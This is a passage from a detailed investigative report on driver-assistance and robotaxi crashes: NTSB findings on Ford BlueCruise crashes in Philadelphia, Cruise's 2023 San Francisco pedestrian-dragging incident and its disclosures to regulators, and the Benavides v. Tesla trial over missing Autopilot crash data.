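| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by the phone | Hidden by the phone |
| The phone | Does not apply | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| Low on the windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments; on the left side, it alternated with front windshield |

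The system logged the driver as looking through the windshield whenever he looked at the phone. It could distinguish lower glances, since it classed the top of the wheel and the markers below the windshield as instruments. It misclassified glances at the phone because the camera estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, not how far away he is looking. A phone standing on the wheel rises into the line between the driver's eyes and the road, so he looks in nearly the same direction whether he is looking at the screen or past it. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver and can't detect an object above the wheel that blocks the view.

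The test used only one stand-in, a man 3 inches taller than the woman who crashed, and the NTSB acknowledges that his position may not have matched hers exactly. It still shows that "eyes on the windshield" is compatible with reading a phone, though not that she was reading one. The photograph makes that likely, but someone that drunk might also have held a phone, stared at the road and failed to react.

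### Readings that are easy to misinterpret

Philadelphia also produced several readings that are correct but suggest something false to anyone who doesn't know how the device works.

The Elantra's recorder logged the driver's seat belt as latched, but it was fastened across the seat and he wasn't wearing it. Physical evidence showed that he was getting out, with his door open, when the Ford hit.

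The same recorder logged the Elantra accelerating forward when it was hit from behind. Between 130 and 170 milliseconds after that impact, the acceleration reversed sharply as the Elantra hit the Prius. The front airbag fired at 160 milliseconds in response to this second collision, not because of a malfunction.

The Prius's recorder had no record of the crash, although the impact was easily strong enough to trigger a recording. The NTSB inferred that the car was probably switched off, which fits the police account that it had broken down. Investigators could infer this because they knew of a specific condition that would prevent a recording. They had no such explanation for the empty BlueCruise module in San Antonio, so they could not infer anything about the crash from the missing data.

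The Ford's data contain an "override" entry 0.2 seconds after impact but none in the 2 seconds before it. The collision may have thrown the driver's foot against the accelerator or jerked the wheel, so the entry does not necessarily mean that she took control. Pedal readings from after an impact, such as the one Tesla cited in the Katy case, are therefore weaker evidence of what a driver intended than readings from before it.

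The Ford's forward camera images were too coarse to show whether the Elantra's tail lights were on, but the driver of a Toyota Corolla in the next lane told police he had seen a stopped sedan with its hazard lights flashing.

### Whether another car hid the Elantra

Shortly before the crash, a Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. If the Hyundai had blocked the Ford driver's view until the last moment, even a sober and attentive driver might have had too little time to stop. Data from the BlueCruise module could have shown whether the Hyundai blocked the view, but the module keeps only the last 2 seconds of data before impact.

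| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle detected | Logged type | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 233 ft ahead, about 15 ft to the right | Moving | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | Moving, by default | None |
| 0.4 | 49 ft ahead, slightly to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0.2 | 26 ft ahead, slightly to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0 | At the point of impact | Stationary | Requested |

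The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. At 2.0 seconds, the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, so an object 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right was just past the Elantra in the centre lane. The log also recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds. Dividing the distance by that time gives a closing speed of about 22 mph, which puts the Genesis at about 49 mph.

By then the Genesis had already changed lanes, and the recording doesn't go back far enough to show when. Given the road's curve and crest, the Ford driver had a clear view of the Elantra for at least 524 feet, or about 5 seconds at 71 mph, if no other vehicle was in the way. The module's recording covers less than half of that time.

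This gap weakens the NTSB's conclusion that she had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard. At 71 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 1 g needs about 325 feet to stop. If the Genesis moved aside less than about 3 seconds before impact, an attentive driver going 71 mph could not have stopped in time, though she might have slowed or steered. At 45 mph, the same driver needs about 167 feet, which is less than the distance remaining when the log shows the Genesis already out of the way. Her speed therefore mattered however long the Genesis hid the car.

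The car's combined radar and camera system registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but the car didn't brake because the detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The camera detected no threat, so the NTSB thought the detection probably came from radar alone.

The module also logged a request for a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, but the car may never have delivered the warning. Whether it did makes no difference in this crash, because 0.2 seconds is too short for a driver to react. If the request had come 3 seconds earlier, there would have been a serious question about the driver's share of the blame, because the log doesn't show whether a requested warning was delivered.

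### Both drivers were right about the automation

The San Antonio driver said BlueCruise was on, and the Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive". Ford's data confirmed both statements, which police could not have checked without it. Both drivers described the state of the car more reliably than their own attention or speed. The instrument panel shows the car's mode, but drivers have no similar display of how long they have looked away.

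The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, likely by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It also found that two other factors contributed to the crash. She was driving about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford had poorly integrated its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast.

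The evidence for overreliance is weaker than in San Antonio. Investigators couldn't interview the driver or establish how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance partly because the system had alerted her for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and partly because she apparently held the phone at the top of the wheel to avoid more alerts. But people also hold phones there in ordinary cars so they can glance between the screen and the road. The evidence that she was impaired and speeding is much stronger.

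### Ford's response

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said in a statement that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". ArcaMax quoted the statement, and Ford emailed it to CarPro. The NTSB excluded mechanical defects in both cars, but it also criticised Ford's design of BlueCruise, including the rule that a brief glance restarts the distraction timer and the option to switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running. A system that works as designed can still contribute to a crash. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the BlueCruise module recorded nothing in San Antonio.

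Mast called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". That is clearly true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda. A police officer checked the Ford driver there and found no signs of intoxication, although nobody tested his blood. Shepardson, reporting on the findings, is more precise and writes that Ford noted the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

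Fortune's coverage of the findings (2026) described a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back. The NTSB warned that marketing may give people a false idea of what these systems can do, but it didn't establish that advertising had influenced either driver.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring systems in its new vehicles add up repeated short glances and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone. The NTSB also made recommendations to regulators about recording automation data. Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", and NHTSA told Shepardson that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that in December 2026 Ford announced a second generation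 of BlueCruise, which will take its Fathom pickup from highway on-ramp to off-ramp. The truck goes on sale in 2027, and its driver will still have to watch the road.

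## The Cruise robotaxi collision in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi then ran her over, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. Nobody was inside the taxi to give investigators an account to check, as the Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia had done. The account came instead from the taxi's operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, through its employees' statements, its written reports and the video it chose to show.

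Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with many of Exponent's pages blacked out. Bryant Walker Smith, in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), criticised the redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Outside experts have few other sources. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on these two reports for most of the references in his study of the crash.

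### The collision and the second movement

The pedestrian was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan, whose driver later fled, hit her without braking. Exponent used the robotaxi's camera footage and logs to reconstruct what happened next, counting time from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
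|---|---|---|
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| -1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| -0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 21.5 feet short of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| -0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | First stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi moves off again with her underneath | Rises to 7.7 mph |
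| 5.8 | The software orders an immediate stop | Not given |
| 8.8 | Final stop, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Before the first impact, the software correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not where a collision might throw the pedestrian. The robotaxi was still gaining speed when she landed in front of it.

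Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but by its own figures a very quick driver might just have stopped in time. It calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped short of her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which is 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent expects drivers to take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Software can respond much faster, so the braking calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

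Exponent was much firmer about the second movement, concluding that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

### Why the software pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had taken the impact. Exponent traced the wrong choice through several steps:

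1. The collision detection system correctly registered an impact.
2. To work out where the impact was, it looked up the position at which the software had been tracking the object just before contact. The pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that this system relied on. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane.
3. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the system classed a frontal collision as a side impact.
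4. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response called an outermost lane stop. For a frontal one, it would have made an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software calculated that it still had to move.

Uber's software in Tempe had failed to recognise a pedestrian, and Cruise's software classified this one only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. The damaging error, however, was about her location. Exponent found that the intermittent classification made no difference to the second movement, because the software's post-collision rules treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

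The software also stopped the car for the wrong reason. A camera image shows her leg around the left rear wheel. That wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car immediately. Otherwise, the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet or a full block, the distance Cruise had programmed its cars to search for a safe place to pull over.

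The log of this crash can therefore be complete and correctly timed but still misdescribe the collision. In its *Equipment Recall Report*, Cruise (2023) wrote that the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". The log records both this result and the wheel speeds, but only the wheel speeds are measurements. The system inferred the side impact from a poor view of one leg. An investigator who treated the two alike would conclude that the car had brushed against someone standing next to it. Exponent could correct the error because the car had also saved video, in which the pedestrian's feet and lower legs are visible from the collision to the final stop.

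The video shows that the Nissan hit the pedestrian first, and that the robotaxi then ran over her, stopped and moved off again. It doesn't show why the robotaxi moved again. Only the logs could establish that the software had detected a collision and was carrying out its planned response. From the video alone, a viewer might reasonably suppose that the software had missed the collision altogether.

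Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also reported that, with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was on October 2. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, that result came from the company's own test of a fix designed with knowledge of the crash.

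### What Cruise's staff knew, and when

The closest thing to a driver's account came from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, where staff monitor the cars and receive the first report of a crash. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The first operator was probably wrong about the hood, since Exponent's reconstruction puts her on the Nissan's hood and then on the road. But the two accounts included the essential fact that the car had kept moving. Cruise did not conduct these interviews until October 10 and 12, and Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator.

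A contractor at the scene also had some understanding of what had happened. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped, and he took more than 100 photos and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting them to the usual chat channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The photos and videos were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

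Managers were relying on a worse source, a 14-second video. The car transmitted it at 9:32 p.m., three minutes after the crash, according to the timeline quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was*. The video showed the collision but not the car's second movement. Soon after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which was true as far as they knew.

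At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity told a chat channel of 77 employees that the car had probably moved again with the pedestrian underneath. He had inferred this from the remote assistance data. A full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data. By then, more than 100 people were in a crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed.

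Cruise's leaders decided that morning to leave the press statement as it was. They had a real grievance, because early news stories blamed the robotaxi and the fire department's statement didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop", and several outlets published this. The claim was true in a sense, because the car stood still for a twentieth of a second, but it left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a Forbes article on October 6, which quoted a local politician.

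### Six versions of the video

Cruise employees made or used at least six versions of the footage.

| Version | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian | Nobody outside Cruise, as far as Quinn Emanuel could find |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the pedestrian landing in front of the robotaxi | Probably no regulator, though the agenda for one meeting linked to it |
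| 14 seconds | The robotaxi hitting her, but not the second movement | Police |
| 21 seconds | The 14-second footage slowed down, ending around the robotaxi's impact | Reporters |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras | The whole sequence, including the dragging | City officials and NHTSA on October 3; state regulators later |
| About 9 minutes, six cameras | From a minute before the collision to the emergency response | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), October 13 |

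The longest version was less informative than a shorter one because it left out the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the second movement, and showed only the pedestrian's legs from one side. Even in the 45-second version, the dragging appears in only one of nine small panels.

### What regulators saw on October 3

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video in its meetings with officials and wait for questions, which its staff called letting the video speak for itself.

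The meeting with NHTSA began at 10:30 a.m. Before it, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. But the presenter played the video from his home computer over a poor connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. He paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise told NHTSA what it had missed.

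Participants also recalled an exchange in which someone said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath, but they disagreed about who said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescuers' instruction to keep the car still, but it could easily have given NHTSA the impression that the car had never moved. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

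The DMV's 11:30 a.m. meeting is harder to reconstruct. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop. Almost all the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that the presenter had played the full video, with some interruptions, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic check of the presenter's computer showed that he had the full file, but not whether he had played it.

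Other evidence supports part of Cruise's account. Just after the meeting, the presenter apologised to a colleague for the "bandwidth issues", so the company didn't invent the connection trouble later. When Cruise showed the six-camera video ten days later, a DMV official reportedly objected that it wasn't the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view, which suggests the DMV had seen at least the beginning of the full video.

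The best evidence on whether the DMV saw the end of the video comes from a meeting later on October 3. At 3:30 p.m., Cruise played the full video without technical trouble to the city's transport, police and fire officials. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. If the DMV's officials had clearly seen the same ending, at least one of them would probably have asked too. This isn't certain, because a Cruise executive said that an adviser to the mayor had noticed the second movement that morning and asked nothing about the dragging. But the most likely explanation is that Cruise started the right video and the DMV never properly saw the end.

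Quinn Emanuel reached much the same view but thought the dispute didn't matter, because Cruise should have described the dragging regardless of what the video showed. Two employees said they had heard secondhand that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed. The law firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its account of the DMV's reaction comes mostly from Cruise. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA.

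Cruise and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates robotaxis, disputed whether the company had offered the video at all. A Cruise employee said he had offered to play it during a phone call on October 3, but the CPUC analyst on the call swore that he hadn't. An internal comment written on October 10, before the dispute began, supports the employee's account, although its author wasn't on the call. Cruise later announced that it had "proactively" shared information with the CPUC, including the full video. The CPUC (2023) filed a sworn declaration that this was inaccurate, because Cruise provided the video only after a formal request and more than two weeks after the crash. The declaration is right about this even if the employee did offer to play the video, because offering to play it isn't the same as sharing it.

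### The written reports

NHTSA's reporting order required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The first report, which a paralegal drafted and Cruise filed at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, described nothing after the collision. The paralegal told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging. But a company lawyer who revised the draft did know that the car had moved again. After the NHTSA meeting, he had told a colleague that the video cut out just before the car did so.

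The second report, due after ten days, repeated the first and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any news of the incident and of the pedestrian's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", meaning that he had heard nothing about her condition, and the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. No lawyer appears to have reviewed the report before the paralegal filed it. Cruise did not describe the second movement in these crash reports until November 3, when it filed an update at the urging of General Motors. It had described the movement in its recall report a day earlier.

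Some Cruise staff argued that the reports only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that NHTSA already had the video. The form's wording contradicts the first argument, but NHTSA did have the video, which had arrived 57 minutes before the first report. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying that it discovered the missing details by viewing video it had requested. Anyone with only the written report would have had no reason to suspect that the car had moved again.

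### Penalties, and the question of intent

Cruise reached an $8 million settlement with the pedestrian, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The authorities acted on several grounds:

- **The DMV** suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It cited the danger of the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which it said had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe.
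- **The CPUC** imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. SFist noted that the state rejected calls for an independent investigation.
- **NHTSA** imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty because the first two written reports left out the dragging. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add details about the automation's role.
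- **Federal prosecutors** charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in November 2024 and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

The criminal charge is difficult to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm argued that it would have made no sense for Cruise to hide the video from the DMV after sending it to NHTSA the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office agreed in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the dragging but technical difficulties had prevented it. The firm's argument is good for the meetings but weaker for the written report, which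 a bad connection could not have affected. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't establish what any particular employee intended.

Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025 without ruling on that question, because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

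## Benavides v. Tesla and the control of crash data

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, in Key Largo, Florida. The car sent Tesla its fullest record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla told lawyers for Benavides Leon's family that it had no such data, and they didn't obtain the record until late 2024. By comparison, NHTSA had Cruise's full video within a day of the San Francisco crash. The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025.

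### The driver's account

George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting, ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside Angulo's Chevrolet Tahoe, parked beyond the junction. At 9:14 p.m., McGee drove through the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck them both.

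McGee immediately blamed himself. He told the 911 operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down, and told police that he had been using "cruise control" and had run the stop sign, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He also told police that he braked as soon as he sat up, but the court treated it as undisputed that he did not brake before the impact. He may have braked just afterwards, as the operator did in Tempe.

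His expectations of Autopilot are harder to establish. He testified that he knew he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop for stop signs, but also that "if there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it". A driver can believe both, and so watch for signs himself while trusting the car to avoid obstacles. But he testified after the crash, when blaming the car could have reduced his own share of the fault, and vehicle logs do not record what a driver believed beforehand.

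### What the car recorded

On roads like this one, Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that he never pressed it more than 20 percent of the way down, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether the override also disabled automatic emergency braking.

The table combines both sides' accounts of the data. Where only a time or only a distance was reported, the other was calculated assuming a steady 62 mph.

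| Before impact | Distance | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 s | About a mile | Visual alert that cruise control would not brake while the driver pressed the accelerator |
| 3.8 s | 350 ft | Radar had detected the Tahoe by this point, according to the plaintiffs |
| 1.9 s | 170 ft | A vehicle marked as detected in the video reconstruction |
| 1.65 s | 150 ft | Autopilot aborted with a visual alert; the car gave no reason |
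| 1.3 s | 116 ft | A pedestrian marked as detected in the video reconstruction |

Whether a warning could have given McGee time to stop depends on the detection distance. Braking at 1 g, the figure the NTSB used for the Fords, a car needs about 130 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs about 265 feet. A warning at 350 feet might therefore have given McGee just enough time, if he had sat up at once. He could not have stopped in time after a warning at 170 feet, although immediate automatic braking might still have prevented the crash. The car neither sounded a collision warning nor applied its emergency brakes. But the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged before trial that he had never conclusively said that emergency braking should have activated.

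Tesla's count of the warnings also differs from the court's. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that McGee received one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The court's account includes only the alert at 66 seconds and the one that accompanied the abort. For both counts to be right, the other three warnings must have come in the first 9 of those 75 seconds, when McGee was still about a mile from the junction, and would not have alerted him to the Tahoe.

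### How the snapshot disappeared

The missing record was a collision snapshot, a file containing video, sensor readings and other data from the Autopilot computer. Martha Avila's family is seeking the same kind of file in the Katy case. McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report testimony that this is standard practice for Teslas.

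The police were the first to ask for the data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes trial testimony from Corporal David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator. Riso said a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to request in a letter instead. Tesla sent him call logs and the owner's manual, but nothing from the Autopilot computer.

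In June 2019, Riso took that computer and the one behind the car's touchscreen to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some files and told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on the computer risked starting a software update and overwriting the deleted snapshot.

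The plaintiffs requested the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found forward-facing video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. Tesla told the court at a hearing in May 2024 that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

That August, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. The two sides agreed on terms for making a complete copy of the computer's memory, which would include deleted files that had not been overwritten. In October 2024, greentheonly opened the copy and within minutes found the deleted data and the server's confirmation that Tesla had received it.

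The snapshot added a record of what the software had detected and planned. The plaintiffs' team used it to make an augmented video, which overlaid the detections and the car's planned path on the camera footage. In the video, the path ran straight through the Tahoe. The ordinary footage could show that the Tahoe was there, but not whether the software had detected it.

Electrek reported that Moore also recovered the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two copies with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, so the plaintiffs could check any copy Tesla produced against the one from the car.

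### Tesla's explanation

Tesla told the court that it had looked in the right places and found nothing. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system unpacks it, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them by trip ID and the ID of the car's Autopilot computer. Staff searched for both IDs. If the index entries were missing, these searches would have failed even though the files were still there.

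This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the missing entries. According to Law360, David Shoemaker, a software manager on the Autopilot team, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but that he didn't know how or why. Thadani and Siddiqui describe testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Someone could have done that without knowing the file mattered to a lawsuit.

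Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He told jurors that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because the data proved that McGee had time to react. But McGee had already admitted that he wasn't looking, so Tesla needed the snapshot much less than the plaintiffs did. The snapshot also contained the plaintiffs' best evidence about what the car had detected.

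The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by ruling in their favour without a trial, or at least by treating Autopilot as defective. She refused in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), issued on April 14. She found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the data, but not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot.

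Electrek's claim that Tesla lied goes further than Judge Bloom's findings. Electrek also says Tesla produced the file in May 2025, but Bloom wrote in an April 2025 order that Tesla had already admitted having the snapshot and that the plaintiffs had received everything they had requested. Bloom found only that the plaintiffs hadn't met the "exceptionally high" standard for proving bad faith, not that Tesla's account was true.

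### Two readings of the same log

With the full data available, the two sides disagreed mainly about what it meant.

| Evidence | Tesla's interpretation | Plaintiffs' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pressed, 62 mph | McGee was commanding the car to go | Autopilot kept steering on a road it wasn't designed for |
| Tahoe and pedestrian detected | The detections came from software that could not brake or steer | The car had the information to warn him and didn't |
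| 23 "strikeouts" in three months | McGee was exceptionally reckless | Tesla recorded his misuse and let it continue |

Drivers who ignored Autopilot's warnings got a "strikeout", which locked them out of the system. After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning chime away from another.

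Tesla's best argument about the detections was that they came from "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features. According to Tesla, the 2019 car's emergency braking was designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in its own lane, and braking for objects elsewhere would have caused dangerous false alarms. If so, the augmented video shows what Tesla's experimental software could detect, and overstates what the working safety systems could have acted on. But outsiders can't tell from a log entry marked "pedestrian" which systems could use it. They would need Tesla's documentation or software to check.

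The same problem affects a map entry that Moore found in the Autopilot computer. Electrek reports that the entry marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone" and that Moore testified the car knew it was in one, yet Autopilot neither disengaged nor issued a warning. Tesla's motion says the company had flagged the road for reduced speed, so "restricted" could refer to the 45 mph limit rather than a ban on automatic steering.

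The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. Tesla's motion states that the car detected them there continuously for the last 20 seconds, while Electrek quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, as saying that the snapshot showed his hands off the wheel. They may have meant different parts of the drive. Tesla's version is compatible with McGee's account, since he could have held the wheel with one hand while searching for his phone with the other. It also supports the plaintiffs' complaint that the monitoring system checked for hands on the wheel but couldn't detect that he was looking at the floor.

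### Legal fault and engineering cause

An engineer looking for the cause of the crash would ask what would have happened under different conditions. If McGee had watched the road, he would almost certainly have stopped. It is much harder to say what would have happened if Autopilot had been unavailable there, and the log covers only the actual drive. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, blamed McGee's complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do, but conceded that it would be "speculative" to say he wouldn't have picked up his phone without Autopilot.

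The jury had to decide whether the car's design was legally defective, which is possible even when a car works exactly as its engineers intended. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The defect must also have contributed to the injury.

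The plaintiffs mainly proposed that Tesla block Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitor drivers better. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers after a fatal 2016 crash. Tesla replied that only one car sold in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, restricted its system to mapped roads, and that only four used cameras to watch the driver. That is decent evidence of industry practice, though an industry can be slow to adopt a useful safeguard.

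### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and 33 percent to Tesla. These shares are a judgement about responsibility and don't mean that Autopilot supplied a third of the physical cause. Tesla objected that the verdict did not identify which alleged defect the jury had accepted. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors agreed with the arguments about road limits and driver monitoring. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that the emergency braking malfunctioned.

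*Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) puts the compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 percent share was about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, respectively. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The dispute over the snapshot may have affected that total. Bloom ruled during the trial that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but jurors had already heard extensive testimony about it, and she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla's motion quotes Cummings as telling the press after the trial that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages were for a cover-up. Cummings wasn't on the jury, but Tesla's objection has some merit, because losing a file after the crash couldn't have contributed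 to the crash.

Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plaintiffs say the cap is three times the full compensatory award, which would put the $200 million in punitive damages well under it.

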